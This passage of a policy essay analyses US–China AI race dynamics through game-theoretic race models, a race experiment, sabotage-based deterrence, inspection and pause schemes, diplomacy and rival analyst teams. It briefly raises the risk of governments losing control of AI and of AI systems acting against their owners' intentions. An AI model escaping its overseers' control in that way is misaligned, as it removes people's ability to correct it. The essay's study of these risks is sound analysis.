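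The most important question is whether a small lead could be decisive, and the Cold War does not settle it. A small lead in missiles was not decisive, because a few hundred surviving warheads were enough to retaliate. Pruet and colleagues discuss essays arguing that even a small lead in AI could give a country a decisive advantage, and they give an example of how. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the world would have a century's worth of progress by 2040, and missile submarines might no longer be safe. A six-month lead would then equal five years of research at the earlier pace.

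That calculation covers only laboratory work, however. A navy would still have to build the sensors and put them to sea, and according to The Cipher Brief's article on military AI, armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Mateusz doubts that even a large lead would be enough, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Those wars are imperfect evidence, because the United States could have destroyed either enemy had it been willing to accept the consequences, but they do show that dominating another country takes more than being stronger.

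### Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that better information can do harm in a race to build a dangerous technology. It seems clear, however, that better information would have prevented the missile gap.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

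With two teams, the winner's safety level (never more than 1) depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, it is μ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it is that capability / (1 + e).
- If everyone knows everything, it is the leader's margin over the other team / e.

Suppose that e = 1 and the teams have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.9. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses 2.0 / 2 = 1, which is complete safety. If it learns that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it chooses 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, their formulas give these risks:

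| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When capability varies widely, full information is more dangerous than private information. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and two weak teams meet less often than two teams of similar strength. In the fourth row, where there is less enmity and the range of capability is narrow, full information is safer.

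The team with the higher score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added some. They call a team's capability minus its safety its performance, and set the chance that team A wins at:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's performance − B's performance)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A team that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. When m is low, luck matters more and cutting safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so both teams take more care. In the main example, full information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

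Whether openness makes an AI race safer depends partly on whether a small lead is decisive, which nobody knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that races are less decisive early on, while progress is still uncertain, and that hype about rapid progress could encourage governments to cut corners. Writing in 2023, they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Someone who now expects it within a few years would have to assume that a lead is more decisive (a higher m), and might reach the opposite conclusion about openness.

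They also apply their model to the missile gap, but less convincingly. They argue that Americans raced because they believed they were behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by revealing its true strength. But the United States had about 40 ICBMs when it learned in 1961 that it wasn't behind, and it went on to build 1,000. The model also describes the risk of an accident with an unsafe technology, while the main danger of the missile race was war. The atomic bomb is a better example of theirs, because Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

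These models don't quite test worst-case reasoning, because their players may be ignorant but are never biased. In the private case, they know the true range of their rival's capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another two-player model, leaves uncertainty about the gap to future work. The 2013 formula does suggest what a biased estimate might do. Suppose that e is 1 and the leader is really 0.8 ahead. If it knows this, it runs a 20 percent risk of disaster, but if it assumes the worst and thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it runs a 90 percent risk, even though its rival has done nothing different. The 2013 paper doesn't report this result, which is inferred from its formula, but it captures the main objection to Kuiken's advice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials who cannot accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit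 chance of losing control of AI.

There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs, choosing each round between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. Neither of the two preregistered hypotheses was supported. The size of the risk made no significant difference between the two higher-risk versions of the game, and neither did players' general attitude to risk. Further analysis found that players were more likely to take the risky step after their opponent had, and when they were behind. The first effect held in every version of the analysis, but the second was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 in the other). The title therefore overstates the result, and players' choices in a game are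 weak evidence of how a government would act.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when rivals would agree to stop. In their first model, each of two firms would rather stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did too. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops gains nothing from its rival until the rival notices. But with faster detection, a firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other moderately, a modest improvement in transparency can therefore make an early stop impossible, and a larger one can make it possible again.

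In the second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that both of its models may apply to the United States and China. If so, secrecy is dangerous partly because neither side can safely slow down while the other might be hiding something, even if neither is.

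### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that major powers restrain each other's AI programs through deterrence. They thought no major power would let a rival gain dominance through AI, or lose control of an AI, if it could prevent either. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project by hacking it or, in the extreme, destroying its data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

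The name makes the two sound more alike than they are. A government that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until it has been attacked, and it will know when that happens. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government that relies on it must know that the project exists, where it is and how close it is to success. American analysts disagreed over a question like the last one when Soviet missile tests stopped in 1958, even though they could track the missiles by radar.

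Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 200 projects, it would flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects, so about two alarms in three would be false. An agency that assumes the worst will raise even more false alarms, as the KGB did when it searched for signs of an American attack.

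Mateusz, a critic of racing, warns of a related danger, that China might launch a military strike if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Supporters of deterrence could answer that this danger exists anyway, and that stating the threat openly gives both sides a reason to avoid provoking a strike. They could add that a cyberattack that ruins a training run is a much smaller step than a missile strike. That reply would be fair if the line between acceptable and unacceptable projects were clear, but with AI it isn't, because the same data center can serve customers one month and train a dangerous model the next.

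The threat of sabotage could also make intelligence worse, because a government that expects it has good reason to hide its data centers or spread them out. The government might instead open them to inspection to prove that they are harmless, but that would give its rival a list of targets.

### Inspections and talks

Inspection is the most direct way to reduce uncertainty about a rival's AI program, and the Cold War gives some reason to hope it can work. Brezhnev's promise to limit production of the Backfire bomber was useful because American photo interpreters could count the bombers.

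The most detailed proposal for AI is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under its terms, as described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would pause in 2035, once AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only in audited data centers.

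Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long such a pause could hold. In his model the follower advances in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the gap to the leader

The second term stands for knowledge that spreads from the leader. At the start it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, and it shrinks as the gap closes. A follower that is six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later will catch up faster. After 24 months it needs only 5.74. The less time the other side has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth:

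| Terms | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| Basic case | month 18.9 |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan chose many of these numbers for illustration, so the dates mean little. The direction of the result is more believable. It suggests that a long pause would need to limit new chips as well as training. The problem would be harder if the two countries were more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

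The model includes the cost of inspectors but ignores the secrets they might learn. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's secrets. That risk could be high for AI because a stolen AI model is so easy to use. *The IAEA Solution*, a study named after the international nuclear inspectorate, proposes a bargain in which the leading country shares other discoveries and the country behind gives up the dangerous technology in return. It would be hard to persuade Americans who already suspect China of stealing what it wants to accept such a bargain.

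Diplomacy is far behind these schemes. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, which Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes as a sign of growing international consensus. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect its launch systems to verify compliance. In September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and, according to the United States, a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help in a crisis if one side's system did something its owners had not intended, but neither it nor the dialogue provides a way to count chips. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses came five years after McNamara's talk with Kosygin, while the measured lag between the two countries in AI is a matter of months.

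### Rival teams of analysts

American agencies could improve their estimates without any agreement. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and a report on the whole Chinese industry twice a year. He also argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do instead of how far they trail American ones, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if an American model is better. This avoids much of the argument over the gap. But 72 hours may be too short. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model can do more when given more computing power to reason with, so a quick test may underrate it.

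Remler's six recommendations do not include a second team to challenge the first. That idea and the idea of using two opposed teams are both inferences from the 1976 Team B exercise. One team could argue that China is further ahead than it appears, and the other that it is further behind. Each team would forecast how the next DeepSeek or Qwen model will score on tests that its developer has not seen. The agencies had to wait more than seven years to score Team B's Backfire forecast, but they could score these forecasts within months and give more weight to the team that had been right.

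That record would help much less in judging a secret government project or what Chinese leaders intend to do with AI. There, the teams could at least say in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong, such as large purchases of chips that no known company is using, or a well-funded laboratory whose researchers suddenly stop publishing.
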